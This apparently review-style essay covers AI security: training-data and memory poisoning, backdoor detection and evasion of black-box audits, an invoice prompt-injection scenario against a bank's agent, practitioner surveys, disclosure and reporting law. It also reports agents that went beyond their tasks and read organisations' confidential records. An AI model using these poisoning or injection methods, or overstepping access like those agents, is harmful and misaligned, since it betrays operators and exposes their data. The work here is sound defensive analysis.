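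In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described two simple ways to guarantee that malicious data enters a training dataset in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. An attacker could buy expired domains that the dataset links to, or edit a source such as Wikipedia just before a snapshot is taken. The team knew of no real attack of this kind at the time. They also gave the makers of a popular download tool a way to check that files had not changed.

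Since then, researchers have looked for routes that don't depend on a particular dataset. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections. They simulated the whole process on archived pages, so as not to spam real sites. About 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of those got through the filters that developers use. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in training data is therefore

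0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in. An attacker who skipped pages without comments would need to try only about 6,300 (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)). A program could post on that many pages, though moderators would delete some of the posts and many sites require an account.

This makes poisoning look easier than it probably is. The planted comments averaged 38 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged about 1,680 tokens. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the signal from gibberish but preserved about two thirds of planted claims. So the gibberish backdoor, which is the easiest to teach, is also one of the easiest to filter out, while a plausible opinion is more likely to get through.

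Opinions that attackers plant may not last, though. Graf and colleagues trained models on comments favouring one of two competitors, such as Boeing and Airbus, and the models came to prefer the attacker's choice. After post-training, the smallest model kept about 40% of this effect, but models with 709 million parameters or more kept less than 15%. In the experiment with agents, by contrast, larger models were more vulnerable. One possible reason for the difference is that ordinary post-training includes many questions about products and companies, which could correct a bias, but no examples with a secret trigger.

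### The Pravda network

A group that owns enough websites can publish on them instead of posting in comment sections. The Pravda network, a set of about 150 pro-Russian sites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. That is seven times the number of documents in the experiment with agents. The sites mostly repeat Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. Few people read them, so some researchers suspected that the sites were meant for AI systems.

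The Decoder reports that in March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots with 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. NewsGuard thought the network was deliberately trying to influence chatbots, a strategy others have called "LLM grooming".

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disagreed. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited Kremlin-linked sites, according to an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). Alyukov and colleagues attributed the citations to data voids, subjects on which a search finds few reliable sources. A chatbot that searches for an obscure rumour will find the sites that invented it if hardly anyone else has written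 about it.

Both tests were small and used different questions and chatbots, so both results could be accurate for their own samples. The later test also ran after NewsGuard had published its findings, so companies could have fixed some of the answers by then, especially to the questions that received publicity.

The two explanations are also compatible. A data void explains why a chatbot repeats a story, but somebody may have filled the void on purpose. The researchers who introduced the term "grooming" wrote only of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

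Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes a NewsGuard statement that refers to "retrieved data", the pages a chatbot finds when it searches, although later accounts often describe the case as poisoned training data. With search, a chatbot can repeat a story published that morning without any change to the model. Researchers could distinguish retrieval from training by asking the same questions with web search turned off. If the false claims persisted, they would have to come from training.

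Pravda's websites are public and several organisations have studied them, yet these organisations still disagree about whether the campaign changed what chatbots tell people. A smaller campaign that nobody suspected would be much harder to recognise.

### Poisoned memory

Poisoning an assistant's memory can work faster because the attacker doesn't have to wait for a developer to train a new model. One email or web page may be enough. David Kasabji of the IT services company Conscia said in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that researchers were still the main people demonstrating the technique, which gave organisations time to prepare.

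As far as anyone knows, that is probably true of criminals. But the 31 companies Microsoft caught planting recommendations in assistants' memories were already using a mild form of it. They were easy to catch because they had put the text in links that people emailed.

A less public attempt could easily go unnoticed. Kasabji points out that there may be no malware or stolen password for security software to detect, and that the effect may come weeks later. A buyer whose assistant recommends a slightly worse supplier has no particular reason to investigate.

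Researchers may have overstated how reliably the attack works. One early method reportedly got its text into memory more than 95% of the time and changed the agent's behaviour more than 70% of the time on most datasets, but *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that the tests largely used idealised conditions. Many studies assume that an assistant stores everything it reads, but real products select what to keep. Defences that check a note before saving it did much worse in *MemPoison* (2026), a set of tests for such attacks, when the attack was more complicated than a plain false statement. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that defences against prompt injection only partly covered memory, and that the settings which made an agent better at long tasks also made it easier to poison.

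One advantage of memory for defenders is that the notes are usually readable text, unlike a model's parameters. An operator who keeps old notes, with a record of where each came from, can search them after learning of a new trick.

### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

Methods for finding backdoors work fairly well on small models with simple triggers, but much less well on anything subtle. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on the problem, concluded that backdoors remained difficult to detect and remove, and that defenders needed several overlapping defences.

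Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one of the more practical tools, a scanner that looks for the triggers that activate backdoors. Models tend to memorise some of their training data, including the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner first gets the model to reproduce such text, then picks out suspicious fragments and tests each one. It flags a fragment as a likely trigger if it draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output unusually predictable. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact phrase, because part of a trigger can often activate the backdoor too.

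*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would have about an even chance of flagging none of the 13, and a company using it to check thousands of downloaded models would get hundreds of false alarms.

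Microsoft warns that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, and that it needs a copy of the model's parameters. The largest model Microsoft tested had 14 billion parameters. A model may also recite little that reveals its backdoor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers drew 512 passages from a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one passage was related to the backdoor.

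For *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to test methods for recovering triggers. Their defender knew what bad behaviour to look for but not what set it off. The best method tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often the behaviour appeared. It ranked the true trigger first in 14 of 28 cases. But the researchers had included the trigger among those tokens, and a real defender wouldn't know whether it was there. For two-token triggers, the same set of tokens would give 576 million pairs to try.

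Some of the models also misbehaved after almost any odd input, which made the real trigger hard to tell from false ones. Backdoors without a trigger phrase are even harder to find. One kind made a model speak badly of a certain person whenever he was mentioned, and trying out tokens won't reveal that unless the defender already suspects who the target is. Hughes and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues in which how well detectors worked depended heavily on how intensively the attacker had trained the backdoor. An attacker who knows this can adjust the training to avoid detection.

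A defender with a clean version of the model has a much easier job. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to use the trusted original model to read part of a trigger from a modified model's parameters, without running the modified model. This could help a company that downloads an altered version of a well-known model. It wouldn't help if the pretraining data was poisoned, because the original model would have the backdoor too.

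Most customers can't inspect a model's parameters. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour a particular politician under narrow conditions, and auditors who could only question the models rarely discovered this. Checking the training data worked better, but usually only the developer has that data.

A backdoor may be easier to detect as it activates than while it is dormant. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites controlled tests on known backdoors in which detectors reading a model's internal activity predicted when a backdoor was about to take effect, with over 99% accuracy on one standard measure. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, since even a perfectly hidden trigger has to lead to an action. These checks would stop a strange download more reliably than a biased recommendation.

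### What silence is worth

No public case shows that criminals or a state have put a working backdoor into a major model. How reassuring is that? Suppose we start with a 20% chance that attackers are using some method, and then hear nothing about it. (All the numbers in this calculation are illustrative.)

Suppose attackers use 20 out of 100 methods like this one. If somebody would notice and report a method in use half the time, we would hear about 10 of the 20. Attackers would also be using 10 of the 90 methods we hadn't heard about, so the chance that they use any one of those is 10 / 90, or about 11%.

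If somebody would notice only one time in ten, we would hear about 2 of the 20 methods attackers were using. They would also be using 18 of the 98 we hadn't heard about, or about 18%, so the lack of reports would barely lower our estimate from 20%.

With p for the starting chance and d for the chance that use would come to light, the chance after silence is

p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

| Chance that use would come to light | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% |
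|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |
| 50% | 3% | 11% | 33% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 18% | 47% |

The important unknown is d, the chance that the public hears of an attack. It is easy to overestimate because somebody has to see the effect, recognise it as manipulation and then say so publicly. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 40% and 50%, the chance of all three is only 10%.

The chance that a method becomes public also depends on how often attackers use it. If each use has an independent 1% chance of becoming public, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of ten uses will, and about a 95% chance with 300 uses. A lack of public reports is therefore decent evidence against a mass campaign, but poor evidence against a spy who uses a backdoor twice a year.

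Going longer without detecting an attack doesn't necessarily make a hidden one less likely. If defenders have an independent 50% chance each year of noticing an existing attack, two years without a detection lower the probability that one exists from 20% to about 6%. But if nobody has a tool that could find the attack, the probability stays at 20% however many years pass.

Operators could measure part of d themselves. A red team could put 20 harmless false notes into the memories of a company's assistants, without telling the security staff, and count how many the staff report. If they report two, about 10% would be a reasonable first estimate of d for that company. Like capture-recapture, this would mostly measure how well the staff detect tricks that the red team could think of.

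### Is undetected use likely?

Weak detection is the first reason to suspect that attackers are using methods nobody has detected. An intelligence agency would also have good reason to keep a working backdoor secret, and the group in the RAND study kept the software flaws it knew about from the public for almost seven years on average. A state can also wait for a model to train, and it doesn't have to make a profit.

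But weak detection can't raise the estimate by itself. In the formula, even if d is zero, the chance stays at the 20% we started with. So anyone who thinks secret use is likely needs a reason to start with a higher chance, such as evidence of motive and ability. Experiments like those with planted web text provide some evidence of ability, though only on small models.

People who doubt that attackers are using undetected methods can point out that easier attacks work. Criminals have got models to help them by falsely claiming permission, so few need to spend a year trying to influence a training run. Attackers who poison training data also can't tell whether their documents got through the filters and can't practise on the finished model before its release, and post-training may undo the attack. Anthropic adds that attackers have to choose their documents first, and defenders can inspect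 the data and the model afterwards.

These objections apply strongly to planted web pages but only weakly to some other attack routes. Anyone can take a published model, train a backdoor into it, check that it works and upload the result under a helpful name. The attacker then only has to wait for somebody to download it. Memory poisoning also takes few resources, and attackers can rehearse it on their own accounts.

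The answer probably differs by method. Undetected memory poisoning seems more likely than not, at least in mild commercial forms, because businesses already do it and few victims would notice. Backdoors in downloadable models are plausible, though scanners would catch some of the simple ones. A secret backdoor planted in a leading commercial model through the open web seems much less likely, mainly because the attacker would have great difficulty knowing whether it had worked.

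## Does knowledge of attacks reach the people who run AI systems?

When a researcher describes a trick that fools a bank's accounts agent, someone has to act on it before the agent is any safer. Either someone at the bank has to hear of the trick, realise that it works on the agent, and have the time and authority to respond, or the model's developer has to protect all its customers at once. In about 2020, researchers began asking operators what they knew about attacks. The early studies dealt mostly with classifiers and forecasting models, so their figures are out of date, but the reasons people gave for doing nothing are less so.

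### What practitioners knew before chatbots

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed model developers and security staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Only five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and one interviewee called such attacks an "unknown unknown". Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28.

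*The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) contrasts more than 2,300 research papers published in six years with a survey finding that "almost 90%" of organisations lacked adequate protection. Anderson was also at Microsoft, and the survey figure almost certainly comes from these interviews, so it describes about two dozen organisations. Most were in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health, where one would expect people to know more than average.

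Many of the security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries had already been tested against attacks. Ten organisations rented their models from a cloud provider, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust models. Organisations could therefore believe that someone else had already dealt with attacks.

*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reports similar attitudes from 15 interviews at European start-ups. Seven people doubted that attackers had the motive or ability, and four thought that security against these attacks was someone else's job. One interviewee, whose product let users upload images, wasn't concerned about poisoning because he had not observed much of it, although his company's monitoring could have missed some.

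Some start-ups had protection without knowing it. Several had people checking the data or the model's output to improve quality, which also makes an attack harder. This protection is fragile, because a manager who doesn't know that the check helps against attacks may see it only as a cost and remove it.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and asked whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four, or 17.3%, said yes. The researchers then asked them to describe what had happened:

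| What they described | People |
|---|---|
| An attack on machine learning | 5 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Nothing clear enough to classify | 9 |

Even the five described cases are doubtful. Two were recognition errors in self-driving vehicles that the respondents themselves didn't think anyone had caused on purpose. In the clearest case, workers at a partner company feared that automation would replace them and stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. Asking for a description reduced the rate from 17.3% to 3.6%, or to about 2% excluding the two vehicle cases.

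In the same survey, 28.7% of respondents said they knew about adversarial machine learning. The share is probably lower among practitioners in general, because Grosse and colleagues recruited partly through online communities, including one for a toolkit that tests models against attacks.

Organisations that had experienced a circumvention, or expected one, had more protective measures in place. This may be because organisations learn mainly from attacks on themselves. But the measures may also have come first, since an organisation with better monitoring will notice more attacks.

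### Why known defences went unused

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers they hired through a freelancing site. Nearly half had never heard of attacks on machine learning. Ignorance was only part of the problem, since only one of the 21 had put a defence in place and none monitored a model for attacks.

The interviewers explained the attacks and asked what stood in the way of defending against them. Participants mostly described organisational obstacles. No particular person was responsible for the model's security, so data scientists left it to the security team, which often had no contact with them. Projects were too short to leave time for building a defence. A defence contractor, the only participant with expert colleagues in this area, estimated that a proper team would require three or four very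 expensive people and millions of dollars a year.

Some defences also make a model less accurate. A participant who forecast economic figures said a bank would not accept this because it would lose money. Others were willing to defend their models but wanted a ready-made package in the software they already used, and none knew of one.

Some people underestimated the risk because they misunderstood the attacks. One man's company sold access to its models over the internet, so anybody with an account could send them altered inputs. He thought that an attacker could fool the models only by breaking into the company's servers. Such misunderstandings also came up while the researchers were explaining the attacks, and clearing them up took a detailed discussion. An operator might therefore read a short warning and still think that he is safe.

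Security teams and developers can learn to work together. Kumar and colleagues write that after a worm hit its server software in 2001, Microsoft stopped writing new software for two months and paired its developers with security experts to fix known flaws. They credit the resulting process with a 45% drop in reported flaws between two versions of Windows and a 91% drop between two versions of its database software. The drops are large, though the figures are Microsoft's own and reported flaws can fall for other reasons. Few operators of AI systems could stop work for two months to do the same.

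Knowing about attacks may not change what people build. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed practitioners about how exposed their systems were, for example where their data came from and who had access. In its sample, knowledge of AI security made no difference to exposure. A likely reason is that the business decides who may use a model, not the person who understands the attacks.

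### Newer and larger surveys

A much larger and more varied group of people now needs to know about attacks. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 people who program with AI agents. Nearly a third were freelance or independent developers. About half worked on projects with sensitive data, and 38% worked on live production systems. 91% used at least two agents. The sample isn't representative, but many of these people evidently decide for themselves what an agent may do, with no security team to ask.

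*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited at a conference in 2023, about attacks on AI systems. Respondents with a security background were more concerned, while a machine learning background had no clear link to concern. The survey is too small to show how many operators understand attacks.

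With 12 people, such a result could easily be chance. The researchers made six comparisons and found three links, but only the link between a background in privacy and concern would remain statistically significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons. The study agrees with what Mink and colleagues heard from data scientists, but adds very little evidence.

The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) is much larger, and its publisher has no product to sell. Interviews ran from August to December 2025. A summary for businesses, *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, reports that 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and that 24% of these, or about 7% of all businesses, had security measures for its risks. Some of the other 76% were only considering AI and had nothing to protect yet.

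The security company NCC Group points out that the survey includes only incidents that organisations could identify and were willing to report. The survey therefore doesn't measure how many attacks businesses missed.

Vendors have surveyed people more directly about attacks on AI, but the results are hard to reconcile. AvePoint, which sells software for managing company data, surveyed 750 IT leaders. Enterprise DNA reports that 88.4% of them said their organisations had had at least one security breach related to an AI agent in the past 12 months. Of those affected, 49.6% mentioned manipulation by malicious or untrusted inputs, or about 44% of all the organisations.

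NeuralTrust (2026), which sells protection for agents, surveyed 160 security and data leaders in August and September 2025. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents*, one in five organisations had suffered an agent-related breach. Companies adopted many agents between this survey and AvePoint's, but the rise from 20% to AvePoint's 88% in less than a year is probably due more to differences in what each survey counted as a breach. The most common incident in AvePoint's survey was data leakage, which could include an agent showing a colleague the wrong file.

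NeuralTrust also reports that 40% of the affected organisations estimated their losses at $1 million to $10 million, and 13% estimated more. The affected organisations were a fifth of 160, or 32, so these percentages represent about 13 and four organisations. Losses of this size should have left some trace in court records, insurance claims or company accounts, so either the victims kept them very quiet or the respondents were guessing.

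Neither vendor survey, as reported, checked whether respondents had identified their breaches correctly. If AvePoint's respondents had described their incidents, as Grosse and colleagues' respondents did, the 44% might have fallen as sharply.

Proofpoint's January 2026 survey of more than 1,400 security professionals is more useful on detection. CyberMaterial reports that 52% of organisations were not fully confident that their controls would detect a compromised AI system, but this includes those with only slight doubts, which a careful security manager ought to have. TechInformed reports that half of the organisations with such controls had still experienced an incident, though this figure includes suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones.

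Operators' worries have changed since 2020. When Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would hurt most, data poisoning was the most common answer, with ten votes. They thought the reason might be Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became notorious after users taught it to be abusive. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey from December 2025, only 10% named data poisoning as their top concern, and 52% named data exposure. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* calls these priorities misplaced. That seems too harsh, because many of the flaws found in assistants would have leaked data, while no public case shows that criminals have poisoned a major model.

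None of these surveys measured whether operators would recognise an attack on their own systems. Grosse and colleagues usefully included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model, to check whether people rated it as less relevant than the real ones. People generally did, though some were still very concerned about it. A 2026 survey could describe several real injections and one impossible one, and ask operators which would work on their agents and where they would look for evidence.

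### More papers on attacks than on defences

Academic research may not be producing what operators need. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy research, and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In another set of reviews, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1.

The second ratio overstates the imbalance. Zhang calculated a ratio for each of 15 reviews and took the average, so a few very lopsided reviews can pull it up. Adding up the papers in all 21 reviews in this set gives about 878 on attacks and 557 on defences, or 1.6 to 1.

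Attack papers outnumber defence papers most in security research. Zhang counted 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers at security conferences and journals, compared with 332 and 297 at AI ones. He thinks researchers respond to what gets published. An attack paper only has to show one failure, while a defence paper has to show that a method holds against every attack, including those from attackers who adapt. Nasr and colleagues' retest of twelve defences shows how hard that is.

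Still, the count is a poor measure of how well protected anyone is. A paper proposing a useless defence counts as much as one proposing a good defence, and one new attack can show that a dozen defences don't work. Zhang also notes that companies often keep their defences secret but have little control over attacks that outsiders publish. He counted only papers that someone had cited, and reviews devoted to one kind of attack cite more attacks.

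The imbalance seems to grow by the time knowledge reaches practitioners. Several people in Mink and colleagues' study had heard of attacks by chance, through podcasts, social media or blogs. One said that a podcast had gone into more detail on the hacking than on the modelling. The three participants who had come across the subject at university could each name at least one threat to real systems, but none could describe a concrete defence.

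### One discovery on its way to other operators

Suppose a tester at a bank finds that certain wording in an invoice makes the bank's accounts agent change a supplier's payment details. The bank bought the agent from a software company, which built it on another company's model. The same wording also works on agents built on two rival models.

The tester must first decide whom to tell. The software company can restrict what its agent does, and the developer can train its model to resist the wording, but neither can fix the rival models. AI developers have no agreed way to report a flaw that many models share. Longpre and colleagues argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that outside researchers therefore have to work out for themselves whom to contact and what they may legally test. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that protect honest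 researchers from legal action, and a centre that would pass each report to every company it affects. They designed the form, but the rest depends on developers and governments.

A bug bounty might pay the tester, depending on how its rules classify the discovery. When OpenAI opened its general bug bounty in 2023, it excluded problems with the content of prompts and answers, which ruled out jailbreaks, or ways to get forbidden answers. Google's reward programme for AI products, announced in October 2025, also excludes jailbreaks but pays for attacks that make a product take a harmful action, so the invoice would qualify. Excluding jailbreaks is sensible because a bounty suits a flaw that staff can reproduce and fix, and many jailbreaks are only new wordings of an old weakness. But it gives people who find jailbreaks less reason to report them. Anthropic's bounty for breaking its classifiers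 shows that a company can pay for jailbreaks if it defines narrowly what counts.

Suppose the tester does reach the developer, which retrains its model so that the wording works on 2% of attempts instead of 40%. Hosted models have an advantage over ordinary software here, because operators are better protected as soon as the developer switches to the new model. They don't have to install anything or even have heard of the trick. This is roughly what Kumar and colleagues' respondents hoped for when they left security to their providers.

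The developer can't provide all the protection, though. It doesn't know whether a particular operator requires a person to phone the supplier before an agent changes bank details. An operator who hasn't heard of the trick has no reason to require that call, and remains exposed to the other 2%. An operator running a downloaded copy of the old model gets no protection until somebody replaces that copy.

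The public CVE catalogue numbers software flaws so that everyone can refer to the same one, and Kumar and colleagues listed the lack of such a system for machine learning among the gaps the field had to close. The catalogue can handle flaws in AI products, and EchoLeak has a CVE number, but its records are organized around a product and the versions affected. The invoice wording doesn't fit that format well because it isn't part of any product, works only some of the time on several companies' models, and may stop working when a developer changes a model without changing its name.

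Kumar and colleagues also wanted a shared catalogue of attack techniques, and MITRE's ATLAS now provides one. A security team can learn from ATLAS that attackers may put instructions to an agent in a document, but not which wordings currently work on the team's own agent.

Other operators could learn more from the developer's logs, which might show that somebody had already sent similar invoices to six companies. Developers have good reasons not to publish these logs, which contain customers' private documents, could help competitors, and might help a lawyer show that the company knew about a flaw. A developer could still warn the six companies privately if it searched its logs for the invoices' wording and could tell whose agents received it.

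### Sharing in private

Sharing schemes are meant to avoid some of these problems by keeping the information confidential. In October 2024, MITRE and a group of companies started AI Incident Sharing. An organisation submits an account of an attack or failure, and trusted members receive an anonymised version. Outsiders can see the techniques and case studies that companies have contributed to ATLAS as part of MITRE's wider collaboration with industry, but they can't tell from these how many live incidents members share, or whether one member's report has ever led another to change a setting.

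The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, for sharing information about threats to AI. It would serve critical infrastructure such as power and water companies. Banks and hospitals have long had similar centres for ordinary cyber threats. The proposal is a recommendation with no deadline, budget or duty to contribute, so it has delivered nothing by itself.

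Both schemes involve a trade-off between secrecy and reach. Companies will say more in a small group whose members they trust, but such a group tends to consist of large organisations with security teams. It would leave out the freelancers whom Mink and colleagues interviewed and many of the programmers who now run agents on production systems. Members can help these people only by turning what they learn into safer products or public advice.

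### Intrusions that the victims missed

On 15 October 2026, India's Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) published an advisory about AI agents that had entered real organisations' systems. According to Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, an opinion article, AI developers had been using the agents for research and evaluation. The agents went beyond their tasks and read business records, including personal and confidential ones. None of the affected organisations knew until the developers reviewed their own records and reported the access.

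The advisory provides evidence about detection. It doesn't show how often manipulation succeeds, because attackers had not manipulated these agents. The agents got in through familiar weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and cloud accounts with too many permissions, and a criminal's agent could have used the same ones. In these cases, one company knew about an intrusion for some time while the people whose data it concerned did not.

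The strength of this evidence depends on how many organisations were affected, which CERT-In didn't say. Suppose each had an independent 50% chance of noticing the access. Three organisations would all miss it one time in eight, so we couldn't rule out fairly good detection, but 20 would all miss it only about one time in a million. The victims may also have had unusually weak security, since an agent that wanders into other people's systems will mostly get into the badly protected ones.

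Detecting a manipulated agent could be easier than this, because an operator can log everything its own agent reads and does, whereas the Indian organisations had no access to the agents' prompts or reasoning. It could also be harder, because an intruder logs in from somewhere unexpected, while a manipulated agent is supposed to be in the system.

CERT-In recommends that anyone testing agents block outgoing connections by default, use made-up targets and passwords, stop an agent automatically when it touches somebody else's system, and quickly notify the owner if the agent reaches a real system. Eurasia Review adds that a useful notice should include the time, the kind of data reached, the password or other access used, and the evidence preserved. An operator told only that "an AI agent accessed your systems" wouldn't know what to search for or which password to change.

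### What the law makes companies report

A law could force companies to pass on what they know, but the two best-known AI laws would not cover most of the attacks described so far.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

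- somebody steals or tampers with a model's parameters, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

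The EU AI Act has lower thresholds but also limits who must report. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, must tell the authorities about serious incidents, normally within 15 days. An operator that identifies one must inform the provider. Serious incidents include death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The duties for high-risk systems take effect in stages.

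Applied to manipulated agents, the rules would probably work like this:

| What the manipulated agent does | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a thief $50,000 of its operator's money | No report | Almost certainly no report |
| Emails customers' personal data to a stranger | No report | Arguable |
| Ranks an applicant first because of hidden text in a CV | No report | High-risk use, but a report only if the result breaches a protected right |
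| Disrupts a power grid | Report only if the harm reaches the law's thresholds | Report likely if the disruption is serious and irreversible |

Neither law has a category for manipulation. Both base reporting on the harm caused, so the same injection could be reportable at a power company but not at a furniture shop, which would have no duty to warn other shops. The Indian intrusions wouldn't have been reportable under SB 53 either, since they caused no injuries or damage on that scale.

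The example in the second row of the table might fall under EU data protection law, which requires organisations to report many breaches of personal data. But an organisation can report that customer records leaked without explaining that a sentence in an email caused the leak, and the operator may not know the cause. Eurasia Review also notes that these rules don't cover every developer or every kind of business information. The theft of a design or a bid might therefore go unreported.

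These deadlines could help later victims but not the current one. In September 2026, the security company GreyNoise reported a campaign in which attackers used AI to break into at least 395 organisations through flaws in print-management software. At one American high school, an attacker gained control of the network seven minutes after getting in. A report filed two weeks later could still help protect other schools if the authority receiving it passes on the technical details. SB 53 provides for anonymised annual summaries, which are too slow and too general for that.

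Wider reporting duties would also have drawbacks. If companies had to report every failed injection, most reports would describe attempts like the one about flan, and companies might decide it was safer not to look for them. A narrower duty to report any successful manipulation that moved money, leaked data or changed a system would produce far fewer reports, though operators could still report only what they had noticed.

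### Whether to publish the details

Defenders disagree about how much to say publicly about attacks. Supporters of publishing say that operators can't defend against an attack they haven't heard of, and that developers fix flaws faster when others are watching. Opponents say that a detailed account saves criminals the work of discovering the attack themselves.

Both could be right, and whether publishing helps depends on which effect is larger. Suppose two criminal groups know a trick that works on 100 operators, which makes 200 possible pairs of attacker and victim. If publication teaches the trick to 18 more groups but all except five operators protect themselves, there are 20 × 5 = 100 pairs, so publishing has helped. If only half of the operators protect themselves, there are 20 × 50 = 1,000 pairs, and publishing has done a lot of harm. With these invented numbers, publishing helps only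 if fewer than ten operators remain exposed.

The evidence on how many attackers learn from publications is mixed. Google found little use of published injections on the public web, and criminals use simple claims of permission to get help from models. Both findings suggest that many attackers don't read research or don't need it. But one programmer in the Talos collection had an AI tool turn public research on a software flaw into a system for stealing passwords. If agents can do that routinely, more people will be able to use a detailed write-up, including some who couldn't have understood it.

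Publishing a vulnerability can prompt a fix. In the Cline case, the company removed the vulnerable agent within 30 minutes of publication, after leaving a private report unanswered for weeks. By then, the attacker had probably copied the researcher's tests. One case can't show whether publication usually helps defenders more than attackers, but this one shows that keeping a technique out of a report may achieve little if the tests are visible.

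The claim that publication helps operators directly looks weaker. Practitioners in Mink and colleagues' study had trouble finding research papers, understanding them and applying them to real systems. One guessed that perhaps one in ten practitioners he knew could read an academic paper. A detailed paper on an injection may therefore reach a criminal with an AI assistant before it reaches the freelancer who runs the vulnerable agent. Its main readers among defenders are developers, security companies and other researchers, and they can protect operators who never read it.

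Those readers need the details that Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 left out. Researchers also need working attacks to test whether a defence still holds, and a description that leaves out how the attacker adapted doesn't help them much.

Some details help defenders more than attackers. Kumar and colleagues explain that analysts in ordinary security share detection rules in a common format called Sigma, so that one person's discovery can protect many organisations. An equivalent for agents might be a rule that flags any change to a supplier's bank details soon after the agent reads an invoice. An operator can use this rule without seeing the malicious invoice, and it would also catch attacks that are worded differently. A rule that looks for the exact wording would be much less useful, because attackers who saw it would know what to rephrase.

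For a flaw in a hosted product, the strongest case is for telling the developer first and publishing the details after it fixes the flaw, or after a set period if it doesn't respond. Few operators should still be exposed by then, and other developers can check their own products. The case for publishing the exact text of an attack that works is weaker when an injection or jailbreak affects many models and has no complete fix, because operators will remain exposed long after they read about it. Finders can still publish how the attack works, which actions it can cause and which limits stop it, and share the text privately with developers who can use it.
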